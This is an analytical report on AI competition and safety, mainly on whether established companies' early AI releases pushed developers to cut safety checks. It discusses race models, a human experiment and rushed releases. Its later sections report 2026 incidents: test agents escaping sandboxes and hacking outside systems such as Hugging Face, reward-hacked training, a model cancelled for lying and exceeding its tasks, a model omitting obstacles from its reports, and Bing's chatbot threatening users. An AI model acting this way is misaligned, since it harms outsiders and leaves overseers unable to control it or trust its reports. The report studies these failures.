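On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An executive order signed the same day required agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but imposed no duties on companies.

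In early December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These checks are useful, but the government can't punish a company that misses the dates. The accord may still have some legal effect in the long run, because voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out. That could matter if somebody sues over an accident.

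### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI safety. Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, EconoTimes, 2026).

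The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control". Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

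If Bessent's account is right, the American government agreed with China to a limit similar to one it had refused to accept from Anthropic. The two limits aren't identical, because an army could use autonomous weapons in a small operation, or in a large one that a person had approved. The Pentagon could also argue that it objected to a supplier setting any limit. But a contract with Anthropic would have been easier to enforce than a spoken agreement between two presidents.

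### A second Atomic Energy Commission?

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force's job is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI (iDNES.cz (2026), *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*), but the administration's AI task force also met the companies in December to discuss their safety commitments. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it gave regulation much less attention.

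But the Commission had far more power over its industry. Nobody could build a commercial reactor without its permit, and construction took years, so its staff could demand changes before a plant started up. An AI company can release a model to millions of people in a day, and no federal agency has a general power to block a release over inadequate testing. Congress dealt with the Commission's conflict of interest in 1974 by splitting it up and giving its licensing powers to a separate regulator. Splitting up the Super Intelligence Force would achieve much less, because it has no licensing powers to transfer.

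## Do models and experiments predict that incumbents' early adoption feeds a race?

Mathematical models of technology races predict that an incumbent's early move into AI can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how it changes the number of competitors, the gap between them, what they stand to win and how much they would mind losing. In a 2026 experiment, people took more risks after a rival had done so, but the data supported neither of the hypotheses registered in advance.

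### Why a small lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is random. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster equally bad for every team.

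A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but it usually has to give up some safety to do so. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses 0.25, and the chance rises to 75%.

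The rule comes from the second team's choice. To overtake the leader with the small lead, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05. It would then succeed about 5% of the time, so overtaking is worth about 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because it gives the second team a 25% chance of an outcome worth 0.2. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader, but it would have one if the leader were any more careful. Lower enmity would also let the leader be more careful. If enmity were 0.4, the leader with the small lead could choose a safety level of 0.5.

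The chance of a disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table gives this chance, calculated from the model's formulas, for teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

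More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many competitors.

More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to cut corners. But this result doesn't always hold. Armstrong and colleagues found that making every team's capability public can be safer than letting teams know only their own, if enmity is low and skill counts for little. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that making capabilities public is usually safer. Some states learn that they are far apart and compete less, although others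 learn that they are close and cut safety drastically. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

### Short races and long ones

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first AI ends the race. Companies that sell AI earn money along the way, and somebody may catch them skipping precautions. *To regulate or not*, led by The Anh Han of Teesside University, includes both. Teams earn a benefit in each round and compete for a large prize at the end. An unsafe team works faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. If anyone catches it in a round, it earns nothing for that round. Some teams always take precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, teams imitate whichever strategy earns the most.

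In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the benefits along the way. Suppose the prize is 100, and unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but each have a 50% chance of a setback. The table shows the first team's expected gain from the prize, adjusted for how soon the race ends.

| First team | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

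Two safe teams share the prize. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize, so its expected payoff is 100 × 1.5 × 50% = 75. Each team does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe. Abiri's two governments face the same problem.

At this speed, competition leads teams to act unsafely, against their common interest, when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the risk of a setback is enough to make them act safely. Below 33%, the teams are better off if they all hurry, and regulation could do more harm than good, according to the paper. The chance of getting caught makes little difference in a short race, because a team that is caught loses only one round's benefit.

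In a long race, by contrast, the prize is so distant that the benefit from each round matters more. Unsafe teams become rare if the chance of either a setback or detection is high enough.

Even a mistaken belief that a race is under way may lead people to cut corners, as Han and other researchers point out in later work on rewards and punishments.

### Laggards, and safety improvements that backfire

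In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state will deploy a dangerous technology before it understands it. In their model, two states learn more over time, partly by luck. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that is behind can still win if it gets lucky.

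As a simplified example, suppose such a state rates the harm it would suffer from a disaster at 100 and from losing the race at 60, and it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has, it has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from deploying is 11 from the disaster plus 42 from losing, or 53 in total. Because this is less than the 60 it would suffer by waiting, the state gambles on deployment.

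The laggard would wait if losing the race meant a loss of only 30, because gambling would then carry an expected loss of 32. It would also wait if its chance of winning were only 5%, because the expected loss from gambling would then be about 61. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that badly wants to avoid losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it catches up, it may become more careful, since it can build an equally powerful version more safely. Under these conditions, a close race is safer than an uneven one. If the states are less hostile or the laggard is weak, a close race is more dangerous, because the laggard deploys nothing until it catches up.

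In the model, making a technology safer can also increase the overall risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. Safety research that reduced the risk per use from just over 20% to just under 17% would make a disaster more likely, although any further reduction would help. Bitter enemies are more likely to be using the most powerful version already, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

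When their model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues consider only the least dangerous one, so real outcomes could be more dangerous. Their main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, which makes the results somewhat more relevant to a company whose faulty product mainly hurts its own business.

### Why slow adoption can be best even without a race

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for gradual adoption using a model in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new one causes a disaster, some sectors won't be able to switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm pupils' education.

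Waiting is useful because people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. By the model's formula, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

Suppose a sector would gain 10 by adopting this year instead of next year, but would lose 3,000 if there were a disaster and it couldn't switch back. At first, the chance of a disaster in a given year is about 1%, and half of the sectors that adopt can't switch back. The expected damage is 0.5% of 3,000, or 15, so the sector should wait. After 20 years without a disaster, the expected damage is only about 6, so it should adopt.

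A company that would pay only 1,000 of the 3,000 has an expected loss of 5 from the start, so it adopts immediately. Companies may even adopt the most dangerous uses first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

In the model's main example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the new technology if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should take longer in the second case because a more capable technology can do more damage. If the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner. These times illustrate the model and aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how likely or how bad a disaster would be.

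In this model, society learns as time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk, or might teach people how to use the technology safely. If it does teach them, it makes sense for a few sectors to adopt it first.

The companies in this model adopt too early because others would bear the damage. They don't respond to their competitors. The model therefore gives a reason to expect incumbents to deploy unsafely, but not to expect that one incumbent's early adoption makes others adopt sooner.

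### What an incumbent's early move changes

Early adoption by an incumbent could change any of four quantities in the race models. The table gives examples in each direction.

| Quantity | More dangerous | Safer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of racers | A technology company starts developing its own models | It buys a start-up that would have competed |
| Gap between racers | A hostile laggard gets close enough to gamble | The leader gets too far ahead to catch |
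| Cost of losing | Large customers sign long contracts with the first good supplier | A company owns shares in its competitor |
| Prize at the end, compared with income along the way | Large customers promise most of their spending to whoever first reaches some goal | They pay for today's models and drop careless suppliers |

Alphabet's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic are an example of the third row. Investing early may make the two companies compete harder, but it also gives them less reason to fear losing to Anthropic.

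The two main models disagree about what happens when an incumbent catches up with the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is the most dangerous position, because a leader with no lead has to give up all safety to win. In Stafford and colleagues' model, catching up can make a hostile laggard act more safely, because it can still win with a weaker, better understood version of the technology. Stafford and colleagues' model probably fits AI companies better, since a company can profit from an AI system that isn't the most powerful. But if customers always switch to the best system available, Armstrong and colleagues' model becomes more realistic.

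None of the race models includes an existing business that a disaster would destroy, although the risk of losing one is among the main reasons to expect incumbents to be careful. Such a business is easy to add to Armstrong and colleagues' model. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can set its safety at 0.25 without losing. If a disaster would also destroy the second team's existing business, worth 1 (as much as the prize), that team has more to lose by cutting corners, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.5. A start-up with no such business would be a more threatening competitor than an incumbent. This gives some support to the view that incumbents slow a race down, but only if the disaster would really damage the incumbent's business.

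### Testing a race on people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and Han, tests a similar race on people. The main analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs, who played competing companies. In each round, players chose either a Safe move, which took them one step forward, or an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

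The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Unsafe moves also paid slightly more in each round, but a player who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Average share of Unsafe moves, from the second round | Expected earnings per player if both always play Unsafe for nine rounds |
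|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 |

Two players who always played Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 each. Racing therefore doesn't reduce the pair's expected earnings when the maximum risk is 10%, but reduces them severely when it is 90%. Players in the 90% group still chose Unsafe more than half the time, and they had some reason to, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat somebody who always plays Safe. In a nine-round game, that move carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, even in this group, and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

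The researchers predicted in advance that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that players' general willingness to take risks, measured by which gambles they chose, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members played Unsafe somewhat more often than players in the other groups.

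They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals' moves. In one version of the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For example, a player with a 45% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 66% chance after an Unsafe one. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

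The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result applies only when both players had just played Safe. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. This is partly expected, because players get ahead by playing Unsafe.

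Patterns that researchers look for after seeing the data are more likely to be due to chance, so the experiment should be repeated to check these results. Even a player's response to a rival's last move may not have been caused by that move, because both players were also reacting to earlier events in the game. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

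If the response to rivals is real, an incumbent that cuts corners could lead its competitors to do the same. It is less clear what would happen if the incumbent moved early but carefully, because players in this game can move faster only by playing Unsafe. Both players also started level with nothing to protect, so neither was in an incumbent's position.

### When other people bear the harm

Only the player who took the risk paid for a setback, so the experiment can't show whether players would take more risks if a stranger had to pay. They might take more because the risk would cost them nothing, or fewer because many people would rather gamble with £2 of their own than with somebody else's health.

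*To regulate or not* also considers setbacks that harm other teams in the race, and its main results stay the same. But those teams stand to gain from the race, which the public may not, so the paper's warning against regulating low-risk races doesn't carry over to cases where most of the harm falls on outsiders.

In the experiment's 10% group, two players who always play Unsafe for nine rounds can expect to earn about 122 units between them, compared with 118 if they always play Safe. If each setback also cost bystanders 1,000 units, the players would cause them an expected 200 units of harm to earn about four more for themselves.

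## Has incumbents' early adoption led to unsafe deployment of AI so far?

Competition, some of it from established companies, has brought several AI releases forward. There is good evidence that developers also cut back their checks for a few of these releases. It is much harder to connect any serious harm to a check that a developer skipped because of a rival.

An episode supports the whole claim only if the developer released earlier because of a rival's move, the developer shortened or skipped checks that were normal at the time, and those checks would probably have caught the harm that followed.

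### How Google gave up its caution

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020, and the company announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives refused to let the public use the chatbot because it didn't meet Google's safety and fairness standards. Two of the engineers behind it left to found the start-up Character.AI, and Google rehired them in 2024.

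CNBC reported that in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more conservative than a small start-up because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation. We would expect this if incumbents slow a race down. But Google earned most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results that a chatbot might displace, so the replacement effect may also have made it more cautious.

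Google's caution didn't last. Its managers declared a "code red", and in January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation that set out plans to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept and to speed up some product reviews. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from Google's own plans. However, the presentation predates Microsoft's announcement of its chatbot, so Google was responding to a start-up, though one that Microsoft funded.

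On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "The race starts today" and told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Google had hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

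Microsoft and Google both bypassed their own safeguards. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in Bing in India without first getting approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it. The newspaper also reported that two Google reviewers recommended against releasing Bard, and that a manager removed the recommendation from their report. The manager said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023 and called it an experiment.

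Bing's chatbot soon threatened users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft said long conversations confused the chatbot, and limited each one to five questions. Testers could have discovered the problem by talking to the chatbot for an hour or two, and at least one user had complained about its hostile replies the previous November. Bing therefore comes closer than any other early release to supporting the whole claim, but there are no reports that it seriously hurt anyone. Microsoft was also trying to get ahead of Google rather than catch up with it. A Microsoft executive had argued in an internal email that the first company to release would win in the long run.

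### Shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to launch before the conference, which left the safety team about a week for its tests. An employee told the Washington Post that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", a remark repeated in TechYes' *Openai safety concerns agi*. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

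The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege in a lawsuit that the rushed release of GPT-4o contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. A few more weeks of the same pre-release safety tests might not have helped, because they mainly covered catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards for people in distress could become less reliable in long conversations. A different kind of test might have revealed this problem.

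In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that his company would "pull up some releases". That April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, and one tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is good evidence that OpenAI faced competitive pressure and that it shortened its tests, but nobody has shown that o3 did harm that longer tests would have prevented.

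Google put the same kind of pressure on OpenAI in November 2025, when its Gemini 3 model did so well that Altman declared a "code red" of his own. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. According to the Wall Street Journal, some employees had asked for more time to improve the model, but OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the code red wasn't the reason for the release date. If the newspaper is right, an incumbent's move sped up a younger competitor's release, although the employees hadn't asked for the time specifically to run safety tests.

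Some developers tested their models but were late to publish the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit the year before, while Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI took about as long to document its research tool, Deep Research, that February. When the document is late, customers start using the model before outsiders can see what the developer found, although the delay doesn't make the model itself more dangerous. Practice has improved since, at least at OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the day the company began releasing the model, and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

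The best-documented case of a company releasing a model despite a warning had no obvious connection with a rival. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubtful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company admitted that it had released the update because users in a trial liked it, even though some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off.

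### Changes to developers' promises

Competition has also weakened some of the safety promises developers made. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge its models' risks. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and decides that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise much.

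Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer have to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that pausing would do little good if others carried on. The old policy had always let Anthropic revise its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones, but many people had understood the promise as binding.

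Both changes show that developers consider their competitors when deciding how careful to be. But the developers didn't cite an incumbent's release as the reason for either change, and a developer can weaken a promise without skipping a test. Later that year, Anthropic delayed training its next model even though its policy no longer required it to.

### Agents that broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then discovered that its Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems before the models were released. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions reports of misbehaviour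 by Google's systems.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios reports that an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack.

In its report, OpenAI blames inadequate monitoring and some of the tasks it gave the agents. The agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of computing power to use on it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways it hadn't intended. It asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse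 the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine why OpenAI had missed the earlier warnings.

Anthropic's incidents happened on an outside company's test system, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The models had been told there was no connection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had relied largely on the test system's settings, without enough other layers of protection. It also thinks flaws in its training tasks may have contributed. When it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, the model became willing to attack simulated outside systems to get a high score.

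Neither company names competition as a cause, but Anthropic comes close to doing so. By spring 2026 it was producing training tasks "faster than our systems could vet them". Its staff sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month, and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. Nobody had decided to cut the checks, but the amount of work had grown beyond what they could handle, as it did at the Atomic Energy Commission during the reactor boom and at the software company that doubled its output.

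In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This makes it plausible that a slower industry would have caught more of the problems, though we can't tell from it which developer was hurrying because of which rival.

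These incidents mostly don't count as unsafe deployment, since the models were being tested and had no contact with customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do. A developer that skipped such tests would have avoided these incidents, but it would have sold a model without knowing what it could do. Still, the companies failed to make basic checks on the tests, such as confirming that a supposedly sealed system was sealed, and outsiders were harmed. Measuring the harm a race can do therefore requires looking beyond customers' safety.

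The incidents disclosed later were less serious but showed that the problem was more widespread. In October Anthropic reported that Claude models had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department (The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*). OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*).

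### What the developers stopped or delayed

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped profitable work several times in 2026 while their rivals carried on, so competition doesn't always override caution.

| When | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Most new product features, while about 150 product engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
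| July–August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its next model |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training for several weeks | Its own incidents |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | Another agent had reached the internet |
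| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't stay reliably within its instructions |
| November | Anthropic | The main training of its next flagship model, by at least six weeks | It wanted stronger safeguards first |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the work costs $100 million, monitoring adds about $20 million, so a competitor that doesn't monitor could do the same work for a sixth less. Askell and colleagues expected careful developers to face this kind of disadvantage.

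But most of the pauses were short, and several came after damage had happened. OpenAI's first repairs were also incomplete. After the July attack it kept some of the connections through which agents might reach the internet, and in September another agent got out. OpenAI blocked internet access while training its most capable models only after the September incident. Its own attack tests found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An earlier and more thorough search for weaknesses might have prevented the September incident.

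OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the model was nearly ready to sell. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

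Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Smaller research projects will continue, so the delay will slow its progress by less than six weeks.

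### Asking for a slower race

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, accusing them of agreeing to restrict competition. Huamani explains that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that competition law forbids the companies from agreeing to a joint slowdown. If a court agrees, a developer that wants to be careful will have to accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone unless the government steps in.

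The companies signed the White House accord later that month, and on 30 November several of them asked for further safeguards. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global agreement to keep humans in control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because only large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance.

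Sacks may be right about the costs, but Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic. Until they become law, a company gives up very little by calling for a slowdown, so its release decisions are better evidence of how seriously it takes the danger.

### Products released since October

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability, the higher of two warning levels in its framework. By late October, OpenAI was selling a cheaper model at the same level, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all paying ChatGPT users and to software developers (Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026)). The framework allows this if the safeguards are strong enough, and Terra has the same protections as Astra. OpenAI also says Terra stays within its instructions more reliably than the model it replaced.

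On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Yet the safety document for GPT-6.2 says that when the new model reports on a task, it more often leaves out obstacles it met. In early tests it was also easier to persuade to break its rules than GPT-6 Astra was, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports. OpenAI tightened the limits on what the model will help with, and says it is investigating the omissions.

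OpenAI knew about these defects when it released the model, which on a strict reading makes the deployment unsafe. But nearly all software goes on sale with known defects, and OpenAI had tested for these and published the results. A useful judgement depends on how much damage the defects could do. An agent that fails to mention a problem could cause serious trouble for a company that relies on the agent's account of its work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's stock market debut, which invites suspicion that it hurried, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

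OpenAI and Anthropic also have unreleased models, and Axios reports that many of their employees believe the most powerful of these can no longer be released safely. If the companies keep holding these models back, that will be strong evidence against the view that competition forces companies to release every model they build.

### How much outsiders can check

Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the companies. METR researchers reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, but they saw only the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their own conclusions.

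METR had much more access for a second review, including to unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, because it thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

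Such access depends on goodwill. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI says it fired all three for mishandling sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising concerns (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

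Anthropic has promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The first evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. This gives Accenture a reason to be lenient, because a harsh evaluation could put that business at risk.

### Would the race have happened without the incumbents?

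Start-ups, not established companies, began the public race to release chatbots. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic, also a start-up at the time, was building a chatbot. Character.AI had already opened its service to the public, so people would probably have been using something like ChatGPT by 2023 even if OpenAI had waited.

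But incumbents played a part before that. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Microsoft's investment, which began with $1 billion in 2019, paid for much of the computing power behind OpenAI's models. Meta was also less cautious than Google. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, it released Galactica, a model for scientists, and withdrew the public version after three days because the model produced convincing nonsense.

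Microsoft's launch of Bing probably affected when Google announced Bard more than whether Google released a chatbot, since Google had already decided to accept more risk. Incumbents contributed more to the AI race by supplying developers with money and customers, which they could do without releasing anything early themselves. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google hadn't invested, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed other backers willing to spend billions, and the race would probably have been smaller and slower.

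It is therefore clearer that incumbents enlarged the race than that they started it. Google now also puts pressure on its competitors, as OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 suggests. If OpenAI and Anthropic count as incumbents too, then incumbents have been responsible for nearly every hurried release since 2024, with DeepSeek the main exception.

### Are younger developers less careful?

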